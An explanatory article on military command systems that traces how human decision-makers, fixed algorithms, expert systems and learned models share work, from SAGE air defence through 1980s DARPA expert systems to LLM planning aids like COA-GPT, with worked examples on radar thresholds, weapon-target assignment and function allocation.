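# Military command systems that combine human decision-makers, decision-support algorithms and expert systems

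## What a command system decides and what can do the deciding

A military command system is the set of people, procedures, communications and machines through which a commander finds out what is happening and directs forces in response. It takes in radar returns, photographs, radio messages and supply figures, and produces orders. Until the 1950s, people made nearly all the decisions needed to turn that information into orders. They now share this work with computers, which do tasks ranging from calculating where two aircraft will meet to proposing which building to strike.

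The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command and control as the exercise of authority and direction by a designated commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. NATO's definition is almost identical. Under Army doctrine, only an individual can command, not an organisation or a headquarters. Commanders can delegate authority to subordinates, but they stay accountable for whatever happens or fails to happen. Machines are part of the "command and control system", the Army's name for the people, processes, networks and command posts that a commander sets up to run operations. So when a computer makes a decision in a headquarters, it does so with a commander's permission, and the commander is accountable for the result.

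*AI in Military C2-Systems*, an article by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, reports that some scholars find the official wording circular. It cites an alternative from McCann and Pigeau, who define command as the creative expression of human will, and control as the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Under these definitions, an algorithm is part of control, however capable it is.

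### One radar contact, from detection to assessment

Air defence shows the chain of decisions most plainly. One example is SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which the United States built in the 1950s to defend against Soviet bombers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which grew up around the project, traces it to the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. A committee under the physicist George Valley then found that a bomber could pass beneath the existing radars' beams by flying low for only about a tenth of its journey. The remedy was to put many radars close together. Someone or something then had to combine the reports from all of them while the bomber was still in the air. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers, write in *Sage* that crews still handled the traffic much as they had in the Second World War. SAGE put a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes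 in each regional "direction centre", where more than a hundred officers and airmen worked with it, most of them at consoles.

A command system first has to detect targets. A radar picks up echoes from rain, birds and hills as well as aircraft, so the system needs a rule for which echoes to report. The rule can miss a real target or raise a false alarm by reporting one that is not there. Lowering the cut-off on echo strength makes a distant bomber appear on the screen sooner, but it also makes more birds appear. In the SAGE prototype, Air Force staff controlled this filtering themselves.

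The system then has to decide which detections belong together. A second echo a few miles from the first may be the same aircraft a little later, or a different aircraft. The SAGE computer placed reports from all its radars on one map and joined them into tracks, which are running records of each detected object's position, motion and presumed identity. When an aircraft left the sector, the computer passed its data to the neighbouring centre so nobody had to find the aircraft again.

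The speaker in *SAGE Talk Transcript* describes tracking operators who passed every unidentified track to a separate identification section. The computer supplied the flight plans of expected friendly aircraft, but the engineers left people to judge whose aircraft each one was. This is harder than it looks because nearly every unidentified aircraft in peacetime is harmless. Suppose 10,000 aircraft cross a sector and 10 of them are hostile. A procedure that flags 99 per cent of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others gives about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were hostile, the same procedure would give 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones. The share of aircraft that are hostile, before anyone has looked at the evidence, is the base rate. It can change overnight when a war begins, which changes how likely an alarm is to be correct.

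After identifying an aircraft as hostile, the staff must judge how dangerous it is by considering where it is going, how soon it will arrive and what it could do there. A reconnaissance plane on its way home is less dangerous than a bomber ten minutes from Boston. The staff then choose a response. SAGE operators could call up predicted interception points, the state of weapons and airbases, and the weather at each base, then match an interceptor to the target.

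Somebody must also authorise the attack. Everett and colleagues list the commitment of weapons, with identification, among the tactical judgements that required an operator. Designers can build this step in two ways. Under approval, nothing happens until a person agrees. Under veto, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it; the Patriot air-defence missile system has an automatic mode of this sort. The difference matters most when the person is overloaded or cut off, since silence holds fire under approval and releases it under veto. (Military writers often call the first "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop".)

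Once the operators committed an interceptor, the computer sent it guidance. In one early trial, the computer steered a B-26 directly through its autopilot. The pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot finish the interception. This is supervisory control, in which the machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene.

The last step is assessment, in which the centre determines whether the interceptor stopped the bomber or another is needed. Everett and colleagues stress that nobody can commit new weapons sensibly without knowing how the earlier ones fared. The result feeds back into the first step, so Cardenas (1997), in *Decision Support Systems for Command and Control*, describes the process as a cycle of sensing the situation, deciding what to do, carrying it out, and sensing again.

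A mistake early in this chain carries into the later steps. If the identification section labels an airliner as a bomber, the threat assessment, the choice of interceptor and the authorisation can all be sound given the information available, and the airliner can still be shot down. The authorising officer can catch the mistake only with evidence that did not come through the identification section.

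### Who or what decides

For any of these steps a designer can use a person, a decision-support algorithm or an expert system, and most real systems mix them.

Everett and colleagues thought SAGE needed people because operators recognised certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the day, and because tactical judgement required a human being. The first claim is harder to defend today, at least for tasks such as finding vehicles in photographs. The second is still disputed because there is no test set for cases that nobody has described in advance.

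A decision-support algorithm is a fixed calculation whose result informs a decision. For example, SAGE's program computes a predicted interception point, where the interceptor can meet the bomber, from the bomber's position, course and speed and the interceptor's capabilities. The same inputs give the same answer at any hour. The program cannot take into account anything outside those inputs, such as a radio message that the "bomber" is an airliner with a failed transmitter.

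An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human experts to the facts of a case. For example, a rule might classify an aircraft as probably hostile if it has no flight plan, does not answer an identification signal and is descending towards a defended area. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used the term for any process of human reasoning, planning or deciding that programmers had written as computer rules. Cardenas, an Army officer writing in 1997, was attracted to expert systems by their consistency, expecting the expert's rules of thumb to produce reliable decisions every time.

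Learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data, now fill much of the role once meant for expert systems. DARPA wanted machines that could interpret images, understand language, merge information from many sources and plan. Van Rijn and colleagues assign most of a similar list of tasks to machine learning, with large language models reading intelligence reports and suggesting courses of action, which are plans for which forces do what and in what order. DARPA promised that an expert system could explain the reasoning behind its conclusion, but van Rijn and colleagues count explainability among the unsolved problems of military AI.

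### Too much data, too little time

SAGE did what its designers wanted, within limits they could state. In eight exercises over the winter of 1955–56, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 50 aircraft attacked Boston and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent against them succeeded. By 1957 the prototype could guide interceptors to a success rate of almost 100 per cent, provided that the raid did not exceed the number of interceptions it could direct at once. This limit was serious because an enemy who knew of it would try to exceed it. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the network of 23 linked sites became fully operational in 1963, by which time the principal threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

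The same complaint drove the expert-system programmes of the 1980s. DARPA described crews and staffs who were saturated with information and had to make complex decisions very quickly. Harris (1987), in *Expert systems in C2 systems*, likewise blamed slowness, data saturation and the cognitive limits of the human decision-maker. He noted that meetings sponsored by the U.S. Department of Defense had concluded in 1979 that command and control had no adequate theory from which to derive design principles. Eight years later, he saw no fundamental design method.

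DARPA also complained about the computers already in service, using a radar as its example. The radar's designers meant it to follow any manoeuvre and ignore decoys. In a recent conflict the opposing side, which owned the same model, sent in aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint of the group until it had lost all four. The logical fix was simple, but the forces in the field had no way to install it. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software and fly it out, which took several days even as a crash effort.

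DARPA proposed expert systems because engineers could change their rules quickly. This would have shortened the repair but not saved the first engagement, since somebody still had to notice the new tactic, understand it and write the rule. A person watching the screen might have seen four aircraft at once, but could not have tracked dozens of aircraft all day with the radar's speed and regularity. Every generation of these systems has had to trade the speed and consistency of machines against human judgement in cases the designers did not foresee. The tradeoff is hardest when the need for both is extreme, as in defence against nuclear missiles. DARPA expected this defence to require almost complete reliance on automation because of the short reaction times, but warned in the same passage that the factors bearing on the decision would be highly complex and unpredictable.

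The agency planned to spend about $600 million over the first five years, and War on the Rocks puts the total for 1983 to 1993 at more than $1 billion. Systems were slow to reach the field. *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in those years, reported that much of the Air Force laboratories' work on artificial intelligence and battlefield data fusion was still limited to test beds and demonstrations, though operational use no longer seemed distant.

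Data fusion means combining reports from different sensors and sources into one picture. In the 2020s it became the core of large working platforms such as the U.S. military's Maven Smart System. Van Rijn and colleagues write that sensors now collect more than a staff can read, and that the surplus can paralyse a decision as well as inform it, a problem Valley's committee would have recognised. They look to learned models to filter and correlate the material. But faster processing does not guarantee faster decisions. Cardenas observed in 1997 that commanders tended to wait as long as possible for more information, which left their staffs less time to plan. The models also have a weakness similar to the radar's. Van Rijn and colleagues list small samples, inconsistent data and deliberate deception by an adversary among the conditions that the models handle poorly.

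### Advice and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once somebody has activated it, as a missile battery does when it fires unless its crew intervenes. A system that advises on force makes proposals, and a person gives the order, as when a program produces a list of targets for an officer to sign. The distinction matters a good deal legally and morally, and it is easy to draw on a diagram.

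Whether the program remains an adviser in practice depends on what the officer does with its list. Suppose the list contains 100 targets, of which 5 are wrong. One officer checks each entry against a separate source, catches 4 of the 5 errors and approves the other 96 targets. A second officer has a few seconds for each entry and sees only the program's own display. To be cautious, he refuses 5 at random, which on average blocks 0.25 wrong targets and 4.75 correct ones. The two approval logs look alike, with 96 and 95 approvals. A high acceptance rate therefore proves little, because an officer should accept most recommendations from a good program. Comparing how often the officer refuses wrong recommendations with how often he refuses correct ones is more informative.

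For the second officer, the approval step delays attacks but screens out almost no targets. If he stops refusing altogether, the force attacks exactly the targets that the program chose, as it would if he had only a veto and never used it. Commanders do not appear to want this. A study from the NATO centre, summarised by van Rijn and colleagues, found that the technology for fully autonomous systems exists, mainly at the tactical level, but that commanders still want to make the final decision themselves. To really make that decision, they need time to examine the advice and some evidence that did not come from the machine.

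## How algorithms, expert systems and learned models reach an answer

An officer who checks a machine's advice needs to know roughly how the machine produced it, because a radar filter, a set of expert rules and a language model go wrong for different reasons. Engineers call a component brittle if it works well on the cases its builders prepared for but fails abruptly on others. Every component described below is brittle to some degree, but some give more warning of failure than others.

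### A threshold and an optimiser

A radar receiver divides the sky into cells by distance and direction, measures the energy that returns from each, and reports a detection wherever the energy exceeds a threshold. Even an empty cell contains noise, which occasionally exceeds the threshold and causes a false alarm. In the standard model of receiver noise, the probability of a false alarm in an empty cell is e^(−T), where T is the threshold divided by the average noise. If T is 13.8, this probability is one in a million, so a radar that checks a million cells per sweep raises about one false alarm each time.

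Now suppose an enemy jammer raises the noise to twice the level the engineers assumed, while the threshold stays the same. The formula still holds, but T drops to 6.9, the false-alarm probability rises to one in a thousand, and the operators get about 1,000 false alarms per sweep.

Engineers therefore often let the threshold rise and fall with the noise in neighbouring cells. This brings false alarms back to one per sweep, but an aircraft must return an echo twice as strong to be detected. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the radar first picks up the aircraft at about 84 per cent of the old range. A moving threshold can also hide an aircraft that is close to another, since a strong echo in the next cell counts as noise and raises the threshold for the weaker echo.

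Once the system has tracks on several threats, another calculation can match interceptors to them. This is the weapon-target assignment problem, on which Manne published an early paper in 1958. Give each threat j a value V_j, the damage it will do if it gets through, and give each interceptor i a probability p_ij of destroying threat j. A threat survives only if every interceptor sent against it misses. If the misses are independent, the probability of survival is the product of the separate probabilities of missing, (1 − p_ij). The program looks for the assignment that minimises the total expected loss:

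$$\sum_j V_j \prod_{i \text{ sent to } j} (1 - p_{ij})$$

*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) traces the field to the idea of minimising the expected value of the surviving threats. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states the problem from the attacker's side, using the same mathematics to maximise expected damage.

Suppose a defender has two interceptors and faces two threats, worth 10 and 6. Interceptor A destroys the first threat with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. For interceptor B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. If the defender fires both interceptors, there are four possible assignments.

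| Assignment | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| A at threat 1, B at threat 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.7 = 6.2 |
| A at threat 2, B at threat 1 | 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8 |
| Both at threat 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 6 = 6.8 |
| Both at threat 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 11.26 |

The second assignment, which sends A at threat 2 and B at threat 1, is better because B falls further short of A against threat 2 than against threat 1. Using A in place of B saves 0.2 × 10 = 2 points at threat 1 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points at threat 2. A hurried officer would probably send A at threat 1, because that threat is more valuable and A is more likely to stop it than threat 2.

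With 20 interceptors and 10 threats there are 10^20 possible assignments, too many to list. Finding the best one is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits a version of this result to Lloyd and Witsenhausen. Many programs therefore use shortcuts that find a good assignment without proving that it is the best. Some large cases may still be solved quickly. Bertsimas and Paskov say in the title of a 2025 paper, cited in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), that they can solve large problems "in seconds".

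Choosing the inputs is harder than doing the arithmetic. Someone has to decide that the airfield under threat 1 is worth 10 and the radar station under threat 2 is worth 6. If the airfield were worth 13, A should go to threat 1 after all, and if it were worth more than 15, both interceptors should. Two competent officers could easily disagree by that much. The formula also assumes that the interceptors miss independently, which would be wrong if both steered by the same faulty track.

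The table assumes that the defender fires both interceptors at once. *Distributed Marginal Return* describes newer, dynamic versions that update the pairings between rounds of fire. Suppose the defender fires B at threat 1 and sees the result before firing A. If B hits, A goes to threat 2 and the expected loss is 1.8. If B misses, A goes to threat 1 and the expected loss is 8. Weighted by B's 0.6 chance of hitting and 0.4 chance of missing, the overall expected loss is 4.28. The best simultaneous assignment has an expected loss of 5.8, but a program that assumes one volley cannot find the better plan.

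### Rules taken from experts

*An Expert System Model Using Predicate Transition Nets* (Perdu and Levis, 1988) divides an expert system into three parts. The knowledge base holds the rules, each with conditions and a consequence. The fact base holds the data on the current case and any conclusions the program has reached so far. The inference engine selects rules, checks their conditions against the facts, and adds the new conclusions to the fact base.

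One sample rule classifies a flying object as a fighter plane if it has delta wings and flies at great speed. The inference engine can apply this rule in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the facts. If a radar reports high speed and an observer reports delta wings, the engine infers that the object is a fighter. That conclusion may then satisfy a condition of another rule, such as one that alerts the air-defence officer to any fighter approaching the fleet. In backward chaining, the engine starts from the hypothesis that the object is a fighter, finds the rule that would establish it, and checks the wing shape and speed. If a fact is missing and no other rule supplies it, the program prompts the user for it.

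Evidence is often uncertain, so Perdu and Levis use fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. AND takes the minimum of its conditions, OR takes the maximum, and NOT subtracts the value from 1. In their worked example, E follows from A and B, F follows from C and D, and the goal G follows from E or F. The program works backwards from G, prompting the user for A, which gets 0.9, and then for B, which gets 0.8. E takes the lower value, 0.8. The program treats 0.8 or more as true in an OR, so it gives G a value of 0.8 and stops without examining F, C or D.

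Stopping early saves time, and further evidence could only have raised a maximum. But the user never sees a question about C or D, and looking into them might have made him doubt the whole conclusion.

Perdu and Levis also give a formula for how long an answer takes. The average time is the number of rules checked multiplied by the time per rule, plus the number of questions multiplied by the time the user needs to answer each one. If the program checks 200 rules at a thousandth of a second each and asks ten questions that take five seconds each, the rules take 0.2 seconds and the questions take 50, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the wait. A command team has to weigh this delay against any accuracy the advice adds.

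The fighter rule misclassifies Concorde, an airliner that carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. If "has delta wings" has a value of 1.0 and "flies at great speed" has a value of 0.9, the minimum is 0.9. This is above the cut-off of 0.8, so the program classifies Concorde as a fighter. The inference engine applied the rule correctly, but the rule is wrong because its author did not consider supersonic airliners.

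A programmer can repair this by adding a condition, such as "and does not transmit an airliner's identification code". For a Concorde that transmits the code, the new condition is 0, so the minimum is also 0. But each repair covers a case that somebody has already thought of, and the repaired rule would still classify the American B-58, a delta-wing bomber that also flew at twice the speed of sound, as a fighter.

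The value 0.9 is the lower of two judgements, one about the aircraft's wings and one about its speed. It does not account for the base rate of fighters, so it does not mean that nine out of ten such aircraft are fighters. On a route where Concorde was the only fast delta-wing aircraft, the rule would have given a value near 0.9 and been wrong every time.

However, a person can find the mistake because the fact base keeps a trace of the reasoning. An officer who doubts the word "fighter" can see that it rests on wing shape and speed alone, and may well realise before the programmer does that Concorde, an airliner, also fits that description.

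In *Artificial Intelligence Applied to the Command, Control, Communications, and Intelligence*, written at the U.S. Army War College, Enyart (1983) wanted to use artificial intelligence because conventional software responded only to situations built into its design. The Concorde case shows that expert systems have much the same limit.

### From prototype to service

The military programmes of the 1980s and 1990s began by collecting rules. To build a system that could plan an Army corps's operations, computer scientists asked students at the Army War College how they planned such operations and turned the answers into lists of rules, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a study project. This method captures what experts can put into words, but it is weaker on what they do without noticing and on enemies they have never faced.

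DARPA's Pilot's Associate applied such rules to combat flying, where answers are needed quickly. It was meant to be a "virtual crew member" built from five expert systems, which covered mission planning, aircraft status, the outside situation, tactics, and communication with the pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a demonstration in March 1988 in which the program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised on evasive action. The program took 180 minutes to compute what a pilot would have needed within 30. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers.

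Other faults were harder to fix. Each of the five systems had its own objective, so they sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed's engineers reduced the conflicts by adding a structure that inferred what the pilot was trying to do. But the program could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up, and by about 1991 it was clear that the system would not enter service. The Air Force's managers wrote that year that the field lacked techniques for verifying and validating such programs. This was a serious gap because five sets of rules can interact in far more ways than test flights can cover.

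The AirLand Battle Management programme aimed to use cooperating expert systems to speed up and improve the Army's planning of manoeuvre and fire support in ground warfare (Wedlake and Hirschberg, 1991, *AirLand Battle Management Program decision aids for battle management planning*). The system was still a prototype when McKeown (1994), in *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2*, had six experienced officers judge 19 of its terrain tools from colour prints of the screen. They rated four as usable, four as unusable and the rest in between. They complained about missing legends, colours they could not tell apart, and maps that showed every class of road when they wanted only the fast ones. These tools only displayed data, so the ratings do not measure the quality of the planning rules, but they show how a poor display can put users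 off a planning aid before they reach its advice.

The Marine Corps cancelled its Marine Integrated Fire and Air Support System after long delays and cost overruns, according to *Battlefield Automation*, a report by GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office. Two Marine officers, Albano and Gearhart (1988), then proposed an expert system to help Marine commanders coordinate artillery, aircraft and other supporting weapons in *An Initial Study Examining the Feasibility of Expert System Technology*. They expected it to take over routine work without fatigue, boredom or stress, provided that people entered the inputs correctly and the equipment kept working, both of which are hard to ensure under fire.

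The Navy's fleet-level battle management system at Pearl Harbor cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes by 1987, and its first expert system went into operation monitoring ships in the Pacific. Good Science Project attributes much of this success to how the developers worked. They installed the prototype near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but kept it isolated from real operations. Naval officers used it and told the developers what to change. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, helped U.S. planners schedule the transport of troops and cargo for the 1991 Gulf War. Scheduling suits a computer well because planners can check whether a ship's cargo fits and, unlike an enemy's next move, most of the quantities are known in advance.

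Sixteen years after DARPA launched its programme, *The Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Battlefield Command Systems* (Ryan, 1999) still discussed "potential" roles. Dave McDaniel, a software executive quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *The next 'new frontier' of artificial intelligence*, thought the industry had oversold the technology.

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, automated one slow step in Army planning, in which three or four staff officers spend two to eight hours turning a commander's sketch into a detailed schedule (Kott, Budd and colleagues, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, 2016). The Army and DARPA funded its development from 1996 to 2002.

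The commander still gave CADET the concept, as 2 to 20 high-level tasks. CADET broke each task into smaller ones, assigned units, routes and times, and estimated losses and fuel use. It then applied rules for how the enemy would probably react and how friendly forces should respond. The resulting plan could contain up to 500 actions and took about 20 seconds to produce on a laptop. An officer then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and editing it.

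Kott and colleagues considered methods with stronger mathematical guarantees, including game theory, which computes the best strategy against an opponent who is also choosing one. They rejected game theory partly because a program that generates its own strategy would have trouble staying within the commander's. They therefore did not claim that CADET's plans were optimal, and a poor sketch would produce a plan that was detailed and feasible but still poor.

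In a blind test on five exercise scenarios, nine judges, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, gave CADET's plans and human plans statistically indistinguishable grades. The human plans took about 16 person-hours each, and CADET's took about 0.4. A retired officer edited CADET's output before the judges saw it, so the test compared a staff with one person and a program. The test measured how good the plans looked to experienced officers, and the plans were not used in combat.

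CADET's developers wanted officers to be able to change its rules in the field without a programmer, because tactics change during an operation. This would have addressed DARPA's old complaint about the radar that took days to reprogram, but it would also have let a tired captain add an untested rule to a planning system. CADET remained a prototype, although it influenced RAID, a later DARPA programme whose technology the Army and Marine Corps adopted.

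Deep Green, a DARPA project of the late 2000s, was designed to look further ahead. A commander would draw a plan on a screen, a simulator called Blitzkrieg would generate possible futures from it, and a module called Crystal Ball would update their likelihood with reports from the field and pick out the most useful options. The difficulty is that the number of futures grows so quickly. If each side has three options at each of six decision points, the battle can go 9^6, or 531,441, ways. A program has to discard most of these to remain useful, and a clever enemy has good reason to choose one of the discarded ones.

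### Models trained on examples

Engineers train a learned model on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To train an image classifier, they feed it many labelled photographs. The model multiplies the pixel values by adjustable numbers called weights, passes the results through many layers of similar calculations, and produces a score for each class, such as tank, truck or bus. The training program compares the scores with the correct label, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

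Most classifiers then convert the scores into confidence figures that add up to 100 per cent. The usual formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a photograph of a tank scores 4 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The three powers are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the model's confidence in "tank" is 54.6/64.7, or 84 per cent.

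If the same model is shown a combine harvester, which is not one of its three classes, it might score 2 for tank and −1 for each of the others. The evidence for "tank" is weaker than before, but the confidence rises to 91 per cent because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. The three confidence figures must add up to 100 per cent even when none of the classes is right. This is the same problem as with Concorde, except that the officer has no rule to read.

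A model's confidence figure is useful only if somebody has checked it against results. If 90 per cent of the objects that a model labels "tank" with 90 per cent confidence are tanks, engineers call the model calibrated. Calibration holds for conditions like those of the test. Snow, a new camera angle or fresh camouflage can lower the model's accuracy while its confidence stays high.

A model can also learn the wrong cue from its training data. If every training photograph of a missile launcher shows it on a concrete pad, the concrete predicts the label as well as the launcher does, and nothing in the training favours the launcher. The model will do well on test photographs from the same collection, but in the field it may miss launchers parked on grass and report launchers in empty car parks. An enemy who works out the cue can create false detections by laying empty concrete pads. Adding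 photographs of launchers in other places fixes the problem, but someone must first suspect that the model is relying on the concrete.

Large language models process text, and many now accept images too. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of writing. To produce an answer, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training makes the answers more useful and more likely to follow instructions.

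*Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) explains that COA-GPT, an experimental planning system, places military doctrine and expert knowledge in its model's input. This technique, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A commander adds the mission as text or images and receives proposed courses of action within seconds. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, a paper from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine that an officer could then tell the system that the force should approach from the opposite direction to avoid being seen, and it would immediately revise the plan. They expect early versions to rely heavily on people to refine, analyse and compare the plans.

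Unlike CADET, such a system accepts almost any request in ordinary language and doesn't need rules written for each type of task. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, an assessment of COA-GPT, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, grants that artificial intelligence could speed up operations and reduce the workload of commanders and staff. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) likewise credits language models with "potential" for rapid planning. Ryan used the same word in 1999 about far less capable programs. The discussion of testing below covers the U.S. Air Force's 2025 trials of machine-generated courses of action.

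Unlike CADET, COA-GPT cannot guarantee that every step came from a known rule. Its language model selects words that fit the context, so it can include a bridge that does not exist and describe it as confidently as the real ones. Giving the model a correct map and list of units reduces such fabrication but does not rule it out.

The output can also vary, because most systems select each piece of text partly at random, according to the calculated probabilities. If a plan involves 20 choices and the model takes its most probable option 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of its plans (0.95^20) will follow the most probable option throughout. This variety is useful when a staff wants ideas, but awkward when two headquarters ask the same question and receive different plans. Engineers can reduce the randomness, although a slight change in the question's wording may still change the answer.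 War on the Rocks reports that students at the Marine Corps staff college were more likely to use a language model for mission analysis than for the later steps, which seems sensible because planners want a broad range of ideas during mission analysis.

Ordinary software can catch some of these errors. A program can look up every bridge in a map database and calculate whether a battalion can cover 60 kilometres in the hour that the plan allows. It is harder for a program to check whether the plan is lawful or wise. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) tested 21 commercial language models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the U.S. military's ethics regulation, and reported "critical gaps". Even a perfect score would give limited reassurance, because picking the right rule from a list is easier than noticing, in the middle of a long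 plan, that a rule applies.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to the real task by having models choose military actions turn by turn in a simulated conflict. It tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, general-purpose models from three companies that held contracts with the U.S. Department of Defense. It argues that risks found in these models could plausibly persist in versions retrained for military use. The companies have since released much stronger models, so anyone choosing a system now would have to repeat the test on those.

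In the same simulation, each model returns a list of actions with a written explanation. An expert system's trace records the rules that produced its conclusion, but a language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and the stated reason may not be what drove the choice. An officer can check whether the reason is a good one but cannot safely use it to predict what the model will do next time.

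### The components compared

The table describes typical versions of each component. A design that combines several of them has the weaknesses of each unless one component checks another.

| | Threshold or optimiser | Expert system | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Usually a fraction of a second; large assignment problems can take longer | About 20 seconds for a CADET plan; longer if the program has to question its user | A fraction of a second per image | Seconds for a draft, plus the time to check it |
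| **Explainability** | High: an officer can rework the calculation | High for a single conclusion, through the trace of rules; lower when many rules interact | Low: a score without a reason | Unreliable: readable reasons that may not match the calculation |
| **Predictability** | Same inputs, same answer, unless the shortcut involves chance | Same facts and rules, same answer | Same image, same answer, but a small change in the image can alter it | Answers can vary between runs and between wordings |
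| **Upkeep** | Measure noise again; revise threat values and kill probabilities | Experts and programmers add rules and look for conflicts | Collect and label new images, retrain, test again | Update the documents in the input; test again whenever the model changes |
| **Novel cases** | Solves the old problem correctly | Applies a rule that does not fit, or finds no rule | Assigns a familiar class, sometimes with high confidence | Produces a plausible answer that may rest on invented facts |

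## Dividing the decisions among people and machines

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. A designer can list the decisions the system makes, rate what each one demands, and then choose a component for each and decide how much authority it gets. Knowing the strengths of each component helps only after the first two steps.

### Listing and rating the decisions

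The list should describe what a headquarters actually does. Kalloniatis (2018), in *Next Steps in the Fifth Generation Headquarters Concept*, writes that several projects to build shared planning tools failed partly because the developers followed doctrine rather than practice. Doctrine prescribes a shortened form of deliberate planning for a crisis, but officers running current operations rarely have time even for that. They tend to act on similarities to situations they have met before, so a tool designed from doctrine would automate steps they rarely take.

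The list should also include the choices that engineers make in advance, such as the radar's threshold, the airfield's value of 10, and what a weapon does when its radio link fails.

The designer then rates each decision on five points. The first is the time available, which is the time until action becomes useless minus the time the sensors and weapons need.

The second is the harm done by each kind of error. Let F be the harm from attacking a harmless aircraft, M the harm from letting a hostile one through, and p the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Attacking has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and holding fire has an expected harm of pM, so attacking is better only if p is greater than F/(F + M). If shooting down an airliner is 20 times as bad as missing a bomber, the officer needs to be more than 95 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile. If attacking a harmless aircraft is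 only a quarter as bad as missing a hostile one, the officer needs to be just over 20 per cent sure.

The third consideration is whether a decision can be reversed. An officer can relabel a track or recall a fighter, but cannot recall a bomb that has been dropped. A reversible step, such as sending a fighter to look, can provide evidence for deciding whether to take an irreversible one.

The fourth point is how well anyone can state the rules for a decision. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, take three classes of decision from a NATO guide. In a simple decision, "to know is to decide", and a computer can in principle take it over. In an automatable decision, the right response to each case is also clear, but nobody knows which case will arise, as with a contingency plan. Complex decisions stay with the commander, though a machine may support him. Tolk and Kunde are inconsistent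 about automatable decisions, writing first that machines can "at least help" with them and later that machines can take them over. They also observe that the mathematical tools work best on routine decisions, while commanders most need help with unique ones.

The last rating is for data quality, which covers how complete and current the data are and how easily an enemy could falsify them. Even a perfectly stated rule is of little use if it depends on a signal that anyone can imitate.

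These ratings narrow the choice of component. If the decision reduces to a formula, a fixed algorithm is the easiest component to build and check. If experts can state rules but no formula covers them, an expert system is more suitable. If people can recognise something but cannot explain how, engineers can try a learned model, provided they have enough examples. A decision that fits none of these descriptions needs a person.

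As a shortcut, Kalloniatis proposes choosing the type of system by department. Planners, who reason deliberately, would mainly get rule-based systems, and the staff running current operations would mainly get systems that find statistical patterns. Early critics suggested the reverse, since each group might gain more from a machine that supplies the kind of thinking it lacks the time or habit for. Kalloniatis responded by proposing that the plan itself become a program, with planners entering its logic and operators entering patterns from the field. He also acknowledges that each staff needs some of both types, which is a good reason to choose the type separately for each decision.

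### Fitts's list

The oldest guide to dividing work between people and machines is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control by the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints its 11 statements comparing people with the machines of the day. According to the report, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling what was relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

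Several entries in Fitts's list are out of date. Nobody would now prefer human memory to a database for storing a year of flight plans, and image classifiers recognize some patterns very well. Fitts and his co-authors warned that this could happen, because they could not foresee what machines engineers would build.

The comparison also depends on the person, since a program that does better than the average operator may still do worse than the best one. Wylie, Dick and Mackie, in *Toward a Methodology for Man-Machine Function Allocation*, an early study for DARPA and the U.S. Navy, had to deal with large differences in performance among operators of surveillance systems, and discussed using the best operators as the model for automation.

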